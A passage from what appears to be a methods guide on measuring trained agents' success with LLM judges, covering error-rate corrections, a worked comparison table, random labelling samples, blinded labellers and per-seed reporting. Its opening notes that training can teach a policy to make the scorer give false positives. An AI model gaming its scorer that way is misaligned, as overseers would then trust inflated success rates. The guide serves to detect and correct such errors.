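But its advantage disappears if the error rates change. In the earlier case, where the false positive rate rose to 0.50 and true success stayed at 40%, the old labels give an estimate of 66% with Rogan–Gladen and 58% with prediction-powered inference. Since training can teach a policy to cause false positives, both methods need new labels from the new policy.

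*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a comparison between two models can go wrong. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered MMLU-Pro questions, and Mistral Large judged their answers. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
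| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models made a real lead look like a large deficit, and the interval gave no sign of the error. Even PPI++ overestimated the lead.

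Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will give the right answer. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a wrong answer with high apparent confidence. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the method with the most favourable result.

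### What to report

A report should name the scorer and its version, and state whether the same scorer also supplied the training reward. It should give the cutoff and explain how the researchers chose it. If the cutoff came from clustering, other researchers also need the scores or recordings that were clustered. Gupta and Joshi recommend naming the evaluation scorer separately from the training scorer and reporting both the best and the final checkpoint.

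Reports should give the false positive and false negative rates, measured on the final policy's outputs, along with the counts behind them. The overall bias alone can hide many errors, because false positives and false negatives offset each other. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which moved the overall rate by only 4 points.

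On tasks with an answer key, a team can track the scorer's errors throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers in every run was correct, and so confirmed that the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. On a creative task, people have to label the answers, and a team can afford to label only a sample.

A sample used to estimate the success rate should be random. An audit that focuses on suspicious episodes helps find errors but overrepresents them. Grouping outputs by the model's confidence can improve the estimate if each group's share of the labels matches its share of the outputs. With 200 labels, Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy this way with a typical error of 2.5 points. When they took the same number of labels from every group, the error was 4.6 points, compared with the roughly 2.8 points that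 simple random sampling would give.

The people who label the sample should not see the scorer's verdicts or know which policy produced an episode. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which may have made people more likely to agree with it and so made the judge look more accurate. If two people label some of the same episodes, the report can also state how often they agree.

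The number of training seeds matters as much as the number of test episodes. Fan and colleagues tested three agents for 200 episodes each on finding an ocean. Treating the 600 episodes as independent would give a success rate of 33.4% with a margin of error of only 3.8 points, although the individual runs apparently ranged from almost no success to almost complete success. It is better to list each seed's result, and any interval should come from resampling whole groups of related results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers, resampling each paper with all its reviews, and also varied the judge's error rates to reflect the limited number of labels. For trained agents, the groups would be seeds, but three are too few for a reliable interval.

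A complete statement for one run of the example agent could be as short as this: "The training scorer, with a cutoff of 0.30 that we fixed in advance, passed 480 of 1,000 episodes from the final checkpoint. Two people who could not see its verdicts labelled 200 other random episodes and found 80 successes. The scorer passed 72 of these successes and 24 of the 120 failures. Our PPI++ estimate of the true success rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 45% for this run. We list the other seeds separately."
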